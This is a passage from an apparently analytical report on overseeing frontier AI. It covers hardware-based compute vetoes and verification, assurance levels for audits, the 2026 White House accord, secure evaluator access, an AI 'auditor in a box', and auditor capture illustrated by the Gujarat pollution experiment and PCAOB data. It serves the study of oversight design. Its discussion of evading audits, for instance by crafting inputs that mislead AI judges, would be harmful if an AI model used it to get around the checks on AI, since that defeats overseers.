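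The argument is strongest for chips used to develop new AI models. Stopping those for a few months delays research, but stopping the chips that run existing services could interrupt hospitals and power companies. Aarne and Petrie suggest the veto might cover only the research chips, while the rest run under a fallback ruleset that prevents their use for research. This would make a veto much less destructive, although the line between research and ordinary use would be hard to enforce.

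The weakness of the argument is that a refusal has the same effect on the chip whether the approver has new evidence of danger, wants a trade concession or has lost a key. A group that wants the veto for safety therefore has to accept refusals for every other reason too. That may be acceptable for research chips with a working fallback. Early chips are unlikely to have one, so an extension by majority looks safer for them.

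### How far the chips have come

These arrangements remain proposals. Petrie and Aarne set a target of large-scale deployment by 2027, to cover the data centres that companies planned to build in the second half of the decade. That target was unrealistic, by their own estimates, for the most secure version, which builds the mechanism into the AI chip. They allowed one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they wrote, the process would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding parts to existing machines or changing their built-in software would be quicker but less secure.

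In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how close each was to use. Ansari rated devices that measure computation on the chip, including the flexHEG design, as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. The review repeats an earlier estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if a leading manufacturer had begun in April 2026, when the review appeared, the chips would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest. Ansari also found no prototype of a system in which several parties jointly sign for a training run, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signer as an open question.

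Chips already in use are a further obstacle. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the full mechanism would appear mainly in new chips, while older ones would stay in use for years with few or no guarantees. During that period, a veto would cover only part of the world's computing power. An approver that withheld its signature would shut down the newest, most compliant data centres and leave the old ones running.

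Supporters still think the hardware is worth waiting for. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, argues that purely mathematical methods of checking claims about AI still require far too much computation at this scale. But Ansari warns that states can impose such controls only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that this period may last no longer than it takes to develop the mechanism.

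### Checking instead of signing

States could also agree on rules and check one another's compliance without giving anyone a shutdown switch. If an inspector is absent, the computers keep running and some of their work goes unchecked, so a dispute between governments doesn't automatically shut them down. But inspectors find a violation only after it has happened, and the forbidden model may already exist when other states have to decide how to respond.

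Some crude checks are possible now, without a new chip or a joint signature. Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records and the measurement of power use as ready for deployment. But billing records leave out computers that a company owns, and power use can't distinguish AI training from other heavy work such as climate simulation. Software that examines several signals together has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on owners who are trying to disguise their work.

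*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) goes further and describes how to record all the data that enters and leaves an AI data centre. The design uses simpler components, such as passive splitters for optical fibres and timestamped hashes, in place of a processor that both sides trust, which is among the hardest parts of the chip proposals. A centre with 100,000 AI chips that sent out 200 million tokens (fragments of text) a second would produce about 40 gigabytes of data a second, which equipment already on the market could handle.

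The design is still conceptual, but a single server or rack would be enough for a realistic first test. It also has a privacy problem. If AI outputs follow a standard template, a dishonest inspector could hash likely texts and check them against the recorded hashes to learn what the centre had produced. The proposal describes this as a serious long-run threat, but says the inspector would probably have to know in advance which hashes were worth attacking.

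Hardware designed by rivals can also reduce the need for trust, but it brings back the problem of a missing signer. Aarne and Petrie describe a device in which all data passes through two security processors, one made by each of two opposing blocs. If their outputs differ, the device locks. Neither bloc has to trust the other's processor, and other countries can rely on the device as long as the two blocs don't collude. The design in effect applies a two-of-two rule to every operation, so a fault in either processor could lock the device.

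Ansari argues that treaties can rely on hardware that can be tampered with, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The seals and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, work this way. A broken seal gives other governments a reason to ask questions, even though it doesn't stop a reactor.

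## Who is to audit frontier AI developers, and what they sign

An auditor of a frontier AI developer has to sign an opinion, for example that the company tested its new model properly before releasing it. This is much less definite than a nuclear inspector's report on whether a seal is broken. Like a witness's signature on a log, the opinion is an attestation by one of a few parties. But it depends on the auditor's judgement and on how much the developer let the auditor see, and no cryptographic rule can combine several such opinions into one.

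### Why opinions are hard to count

A k-of-n rule counts signatures on a single statement, but two auditors seldom sign the same statement. Suppose one evaluator in the running example tests a model for three weeks and finds no evidence that it can help with new kinds of cyberattack. The other spends six months interviewing staff and finds that the developer twice skipped its own checks before a release. Both could be right, so an insurer has to read both opinions, since it would learn nothing by counting one as favourable and the other as unfavourable.

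Counting makes more sense when several auditors answer the same question, but someone must still decide how much weight to give a lone objection. Suppose each of three auditors independently has a 60% chance of noticing a serious fault that the developer has hidden, and a 5% chance of objecting to a sound model.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Faulty models stopped | Sound models stopped |
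|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 0.01% |

Blocking a release whenever one auditor objects protects best against a catastrophic fault, but it gives every auditor a veto. Publishing the objection and letting the release go ahead avoids the veto, but it helps only if insurers, customers or regulators act on it.

### Four levels of assurance

In frontier AI auditing, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. They also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition applies to companies whose general-purpose AI is at most a year behind the best. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and social harms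 such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

People who rely on an audit also need to know how thorough it was, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about one AI system and typically takes a few weeks. It would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other industries. The auditor sends requests to several versions of the model, reads the reasoning the model writes before answering, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. For most other matters, the auditor relies on written statements from the company and a few interviews. For example, the auditor could conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. The audit could miss abilities that take skill to draw out and anything the company deliberately hid. A single organisation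 or small team can do the work for an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, though this estimate is very uncertain.

An AAL-2 audit gives moderate assurance and takes months. The auditor sees some of the model's internal workings, samples of its logs, and records of how the company allocates its computers and makes decisions. The company also hands over its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examines is the one customers use. It could then conclude that the company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure for a particular model, but it could still miss problems outside the sample. An accredited organisation leads the audit and takes responsibility for any specialists it brings in. The audit might cost $1 million or more.

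AAL-3, or high assurance, requires an engagement of several years. The auditors have full access to every model, monitor the company continuously, review major decisions as the company makes them, and may examine anything that concerns them. They could then conclude, for example, that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues assume at this level that the monitoring works and that at least one of the several auditors is honest and competent. One such auditor is only enough if they can raise the alarm alone. Under a two-of-three rule, two colluding auditors could outvote the honest one.

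AAL-4, or very high assurance, is meant to withstand determined cheating by a well-resourced company or state. It uses methods borrowed from arms control. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, take hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could conclude that a developer had kept to a limit on computing power even if it had tried to evade it, but they could not rule out a completely new method of cheating or a compromised supply of chips. Governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

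They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. AAL-1 and AAL-2 are much better at catching carelessness than fraud, so honest auditors could still wrongly approve a developer that wanted to deceive them.

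### What a favourable opinion can leave out

An auditor can assess everything they examine correctly and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several examples. The auditor may examine the company's best-known product while staff use a riskier model internally. The company may change the product's filters or give it new tools after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. The company may protect its public service well but leave the stored model vulnerable to theft.

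For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions. They also want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. This would prevent a developer from advertising an old opinion about a model it has since changed. But if a regulator or insurer required a valid opinion at all times, a lapse would raise the same problem as expired rules on a chip. A routine software update could leave the developer without an opinion until the auditor had time to look again.

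### Oversight of the auditors

Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations, because governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts in such a fast-moving field. Governments would accredit or supervise auditors, set minimum requirements for their independence and competence, and penalise negligent or misleading audits. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the auditors' unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself.

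Unlike an outsider who sees only a signature, this oversight body could check which systems the auditors sampled, which requests the company refused, and whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues also propose rules for disagreements between auditor and developer. The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and an independent mediator should quickly settle disputes about access. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, because otherwise a developer could get a better opinion by showing the auditor less. Financial auditing standards already include this rule.

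Full reports would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else might see only a summary or a redacted version. This protects real secrets, but an auditor's doubts could be left out of the public version. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and might gain from demand for audits. Their cost estimates and recommendations should therefore be examined carefully, although people who do this work are also the best placed to describe it.

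### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement begins in 2028 under SB 315, which the state adopted in July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

California and New York have no such annual requirement, but their laws require disclosures that auditors can use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

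A published framework lets an auditor compare a company's promises with its practice. But the company writes the framework, so an auditor could truthfully attest that the company had followed a lax one. The two laws also cover less than Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover. By their assessment, the laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms.

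Federal proposals are less advanced. *The Great American AI Act* (2026) is a discussion draft from June. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill sponsored by Representative Obernolte, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and its full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". Neither is law, and the current federal commitment to outside audits is a voluntary agreement.

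### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" in the name refers to AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety policies, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers:

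1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

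Mascellino's account gives no test of the auditor's independence, no minimum level of access, no assurance level and no duty to publish the findings. A company could apparently meet the third layer with anything from a few weeks of testing to years of continuous monitoring. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the text deliberately light-touch and its reference to future laws vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

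The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the government on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditor may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards for the controls under audit. The companies also aim to hold a board committee review by the end of January but have set no date for the auditors to finish, so the committee could meet before it has an audit to read.

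The auditor's job may also have changed. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the commitment as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", whereas the accord asks the auditor to assess the company's controls. An auditor who monitors safety becomes one of those controls and would then be judging their own work. The statement may simply be loosely worded, but the contracts will need to specify which job the auditor has. The December list also names SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, where the September reports name xAI, so it needs to be clear which company's board will receive the audit.

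### Getting outsiders in safely

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the work of a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, which drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. The taskforce found that developers restrict access because they worry about security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

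Hurel and colleagues divide the security risks into seven categories:

- An evaluator, or someone who breaks into the evaluator's systems, steals the model.
- Someone reconstructs the model's abilities from the information it provides.
- Someone tampers with the model.
- Someone finds a way round its safeguards.
- Confidential material leaks by accident.
- An intruder obtains an evaluator's login details.
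- Access continues after the evaluation has ended.

In their matrix, Hurel and colleagues give each risk an indicative severity for six types of access, which range from questioning a model to reaching its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. They suggest technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They favour giving evaluators only the access they need, for only as long as they need it.

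A shared list makes a vague refusal harder to defend. If a developer says access to a model's internals is too dangerous, an auditor can ask which of the seven risks it means and offer a safeguard. But the framework is voluntary, and it covers outside companies and researchers, not regulators. Google supported the project, and frontier developers took part in the workshops. Their security knowledge was useful, but they have an interest in how much access becomes normal.

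Some safeguards come from other industries. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers. In company mergers, "clean teams" see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The test environment should also stop the developer from watching the tests, since it could use what it sees to prepare its next model. OpenMined, which builds tools for private data analysis, has tried a system that protects both sides with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models outside normal use.

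Splitting an audit among several teams limits how much any one of them could leak. But if one team sees the model, another the computers and a third the decision records, no team has seen enough to sign for the company as a whole. The lead auditor has to rely on the other teams' conclusions, and whoever gives the final signature may be vouching for evidence they were not allowed to see.

### A test plan that needs two signatures

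An "auditor in a box" would let an auditor use a developer's private data to answer an agreed question without seeing the data. The auditor and the developer first write and sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the instructions for an AI model, any ordinary program code, and the output that may leave the box. The model then runs inside a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor described earlier. The hardware attests to which software is running, and neither side can change the plan without the other's signature.

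For example, an auditor might want to know each week whether a developer had trained a model on certain personal data. The developer would send encrypted records to the box, which would return only "yes" or "no". Each answer carries one bit of information, so the output would reveal at most 52 bits about the records in a year.

Agreeing on the plan is harder than running it. A small change in a question's wording can change a language model's answer, so both sides need to see how the model behaves on examples before they sign. The two-of-two rule also gives the developer a veto over any new question, so an auditor who learns of a new danger can't investigate it through the box until the developer agrees. The auditor can likewise veto a plan that is too narrow to be useful.

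The model in the box will sometimes make mistakes. If it had a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, independently of other weeks, the chance of at least one in a year would be 41%. The design therefore lets the developer appeal, either by correcting an error in the data or by proposing a second question whose answer would clear the developer, such as whether a suspicious name belongs to an internal product. The box evaluates the appeal under signed instructions, which prevents either side from using the appeal to widen the test or extract secrets.

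Deliberate deception is a greater problem. The model has to be openly available so that both sides can inspect it, which means a developer could practise on its own copy until it found an input that fooled the model. The plan could authorise several models and have the box select one at random. That would make deception harder, but the studies of AI judges suggest that some inputs would mislead several models at once.

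Like a signed log, the box can't show that the developer supplied everything. Someone with broad access would still have to visit occasionally to confirm that the box was connected to the right systems and to look for activity it didn't cover. The box can make regular checks between visits cheaper.

A prototype runs the whole process on protected hardware, but it isn't ready for confidential material. Anyone can sign in as either party and see both parties' data, and no determined opponent has tested it.

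### Who can say no

The proposals give different people the power to choose an auditor, hear an objection or stop the process.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | How many must agree | Who sees a dissent | If nobody signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 and AAL-2 | The developer, under rules against shopping for a favourable auditor | One evaluator or lead auditor | The board, executives and sometimes a regulator | Customers, insurers and regulators decide how to respond |
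| AAL-3 | No fixed procedure, but auditors need accreditation | Several take part, with no voting rule | An oversight body as well | The same, with the oversight body informed |
| AAL-4 | Someone independent of the developer | Several teams, with no voting rule | Probably governments | Governments would have to agree on a response |
| White House accord | Each company | One auditor | The board committee | The company misses a voluntary commitment |
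| Auditor in a box | The two sides must accept each other | Both, on the test plan | Both, but no one else by default | The test doesn't run |

The accord gives an auditor the least power to enforce an objection. An auditor who finds that the controls don't work reports to a committee of the company's board, and the company can release its model anyway. The committee may well act on the report, particularly if directors fear being blamed later. But customers might not learn of the objection, or be able to tell a refusal to sign from a late audit.

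From 2028, a large developer that fails to get its annual audit will be breaking the law in Illinois. This gives auditors some leverage, but much less if the developer can keep asking until one agrees. If there are ten qualified firms, and each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to approve an unsafe company, there is a 65% chance that at least one would approve it. If the developer had to disclose every firm that had turned it down, an insurer could take into account that nine firms had refused before one signed.

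## How auditors lose their independence, and what restores it

A developer can shop for a lenient firm without corrupting anybody, but capture can compromise even auditors who began as strict and honest. Capture usually happens in one of five ways, and an auditor may face several at once.

### Five routes to capture

Auditors lose their independence most obviously through money. When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who reports bad news can lose next year's contract, while one known for leniency attracts new clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the fee can also be too low to pay for an honest audit. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for a pollution audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors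 evidently skipped some of the measurements and reported figures anyway.

Developers can influence evaluators by controlling their access to models. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may need its permission to see a model before release, and a critical report could put that permission at risk. A developer can also provide access that is of little use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors can do as little with a million documents as with none. Chiodo thinks they mainly need access to people.

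The audited party may also set the scope of an audit. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow set of tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Lawmakers can also set too narrow a scope, without pressure from the auditor's client. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

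Job moves between AI developers and their auditors create conflicts of interest. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it, and one who has just left a developer may have to judge former colleagues' work. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a cooling-off period for anyone moving either way between the industry and its auditors.

Finally, auditors can lose their independence by becoming friends with the people they audit. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo objected that evaluators who get a desk, a badge and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural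 capture". But the plan would also give evaluators the contact with staff that Chiodo says they need. Closer contact lets auditors learn more about a company but makes it harder for them to stay independent.

### An inspector who can be bought

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) uses a simple model to explain why decent pay may not keep an inspector honest. A factory owner employs a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner can see only that the parts arrive, so he hires an engineer to test a sample and report the faults.

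If the engineer and the worker cannot make secret deals, the owner can learn everything the engineer knows by paying the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can cut the worker's pay for each reported fault.

Now suppose that secret deals are possible, that each reported fault costs the worker $10, and that the engineer finds six. An honest report would cost the worker $60. If the worker pays the engineer $30 to report no faults, both are $30 better off. The owner cannot see the payment and has no other information about quality, so cannot challenge the report. In this extreme case the engineer's reports are worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

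Paying the engineer a bounty for each reported fault doesn't help if the engineer and the worker can make their deal before work begins. If the bounty is $10, the same amount the worker loses per fault, the engineer can promise to refund the worker's losses in return for a fixed payment. Carelessness then costs the worker nothing extra. If the bounty is $15, the pair would gain $5 from every faulty part, so the worker might start making faulty parts on purpose.

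In AI auditing, the public or an insurer corresponds to the owner, the auditor to the engineer and the developer to the worker. Tirole expects most hidden rewards to take a form other than money. A developer could offer the auditor a contract for next year, a job or an early look at the next model.

Two remedies also follow from the model. The owner can tie the engineer's pay to any later evidence of quality, such as customers returning faulty parts. The owner can also keep relationships short, because people are more willing to do a favour when they expect to be around for its return. Tirole sees this as one reason organisations hire outside consultants and some civil servants move between posts.

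The engineer in Tirole's model has no professional pride or fear of disgrace, so the model probably exaggerates how readily real auditors would cheat. Its supporting evidence comes largely from studies of organisations, such as the French sociologist Crozier's finding that foremen in a state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. The experiment in Gujarat tests the model much better.

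### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an outside audit every year. The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The state certified auditors and reviewed them every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable.

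Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on an experiment with 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
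3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect this. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, only 19% were in that band and 59% were above the limit.

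Under the old rules, about 85% of the auditors' readings across all pollutants were within the limits, compared with about 56% of the repeat readings. The 29-percentage-point difference consists of false passes, readings that auditors wrongly reported as legal. Under the new system, this difference shrank by 23 points, or about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued for smoke particles, where auditors placed 39% of factories just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

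Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a factory within the limits under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. This is encouraging for AI, where any reform would have to rely largely on the few evaluators that already exist.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few factories under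 the old rules that had extremely high readings. With the most extreme readings capped, the estimated reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14.

### Which part of the package worked

With only 473 factories, Duflo and colleagues could not test the four parts separately. The timing of the changes still gives some clues.

| Result | What can be credited |
|---|---|
| Auditors reported higher pollution from the start of the first year | Random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, as a group |
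| False passes were about 80% lower at the end of the second year | All four parts, as a group |
| Factories reduced their pollution | All four parts, together with a regulator that punished heavy polluters |
| Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year | Probably the pay for accuracy, which began at that moment |
| Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at factories under the old rules | Possibly the repeat readings |

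The last two results did not come from randomized comparisons. Something else could have changed at the start of the second year, and Duflo and colleagues call the evidence on repeat readings tentative.

The experiment did not measure the separate effects of random assignment and central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor whose fee was too low would still skip the measurements, and repeat readings would achieve little if factories could keep hiring the most lenient firm. Certification and the three-year limit applied to both groups, so the experiment did not measure their effects either, but they were not enough to prevent the 29 points of false passes under the old rules.

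The experiment also left open who would pay for a permanent system, because the researchers had raised the money for the central fund themselves.

### METR and its ties to developers

The White House accord lets frontier AI developers keep choosing their own evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. One such group is METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

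Critics point to personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee left to work at METR. Critics have also singled out some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people worried about AI.

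METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers. A spokesperson added that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended.

These replies deal with two of the possible conflicts. If METR takes no money from developers, a developer cannot threaten to cut its fee, and the dates mean that the investigator was not married to a serving OpenAI board member during the investigation. But neither reply covers friendships, future jobs or the need for access. The board seat could also create a conflict in any later investigation of OpenAI, but METR could give that work to somebody else. None of the ties Curi describes is evidence that METR's findings were wrong.

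The complaints are also about opposite biases. An evaluator with friends at a developer might be too lenient, while one who strongly believes that AI is dangerous might be too severe. An organisation could have both biases, but they would need different remedies.

Developers and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to testing models. The second point is supported by Chiodo's argument that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. That is a good reason to hire people who used to work for developers, but not to let them judge their former employer or a spouse's organisation.

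Outsiders would have other conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its staff may have fewer friends at the frontier developers, but the company needs to keep its clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals would have little reason to be lenient, but they would have strong incentives to exaggerate faults and look for secrets.

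### When there are too few firms to lose one

When there are few auditors, removing a bad one also does more harm. In 2005 US prosecutors chose not to indict KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, over tax shelters. An indictment might have put the firm out of business and left its clients with only three others of comparable size. The Big Four still audit about 80% of the US stock market by value, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

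Rules against conflicts of interest further reduce the choice of auditor. If four firms are qualified to audit frontier AI, and each has a separate 30% chance of a disqualifying tie to a particular developer, there is an 8% chance that fewer than two are eligible, which leaves that developer no choice. If the authorities remove one of the four for bad work, the chance rises to 22%. With ten qualified firms, the chance would be about 0.01%, and removing one would hardly matter. Training more auditors therefore also makes the threat to remove firms for bad work more credible.

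### The regulator that inspects auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee US accounting firms. Every year it inspects firms with at least 100 public companies as clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors examine a sample of each firm's audits, choosing most because they look risky and some at random. They record a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A finding, when the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, even if the company's accounts were correct.

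The latest results, published in August 2026, cover inspections carried out in 2025.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Inspectors look for risky audits, so these rates are probably higher than the rates for all the firms' work. Results are much worse for audits of brokerage firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before.

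Ernst & Young credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also reports meaningful progress, though the Center represents the audit industry.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that its inspections have become more lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that earlier trends pointed to a combined rate of 14% to 17% for the Big Four, not 8%. The chance that sampling luck alone would produce so large a drop is about 1 in 14,000. A firm can ask the board to change a draft report, then ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, to review the final version. In 2025 the Big Four's reports all carried the same date, but in 2026 the dates ran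 from 21 May to 22 July, with Ernst & Young's last. Kramer thinks the board may have removed findings at the firms' request. The board's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at Ernst & Young, and the public does not know whether they stepped aside from decisions about the firm.

Kramer admits that this is speculation, and some of the evidence is against it. The PCAOB's present chairman took office in February 2026, but its acting chair had already reported improvement in the early findings from 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, though proportionally less than the Big Four. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the law keeps draft reports and firms' challenges secret.

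The PCAOB's wider position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the year. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close the office that represents investors. The PCAOB still has a substantial budget, set at $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

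Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* describes a PCAOB plan to inspect each firm's system of quality control instead of looking for faults in particular audits. A good system should prevent faults across thousands of audits, but checking only the system resembles the audits that missed eMudhra's weak keys. Gujarat's repeat readings, by contrast, checked individual results. The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

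### Accreditation and disclosure

Desai argues that the White House accord needs minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts, independent reviews of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, a fact disclosed in the Fortune article. Schellman would profit if developers had to hire accredited firms, but the accord does lack the safeguards Desai lists.

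Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but it does little to change the incentives of those who qualify. Gujarat's auditors were certified and had the required degrees. Strict criteria could also protect established firms from new competitors, in a field that needs more firms. An accrediting body that depends on those firms for fees or staff would have little reason to resist such criteria.

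Disclosing ties is easy, and Brundage and colleagues want it to be mandatory for financial relationships. But as the METR dispute shows, people who know about a marriage or a former job still have to decide how much it matters. If every qualified auditor discloses similar ties, an insurer learns little about which to trust. Disclosure is more useful when it is paired with a rule, such as one that bars people from auditing a company where they worked in the past two years.

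### Assignment and pooled funding

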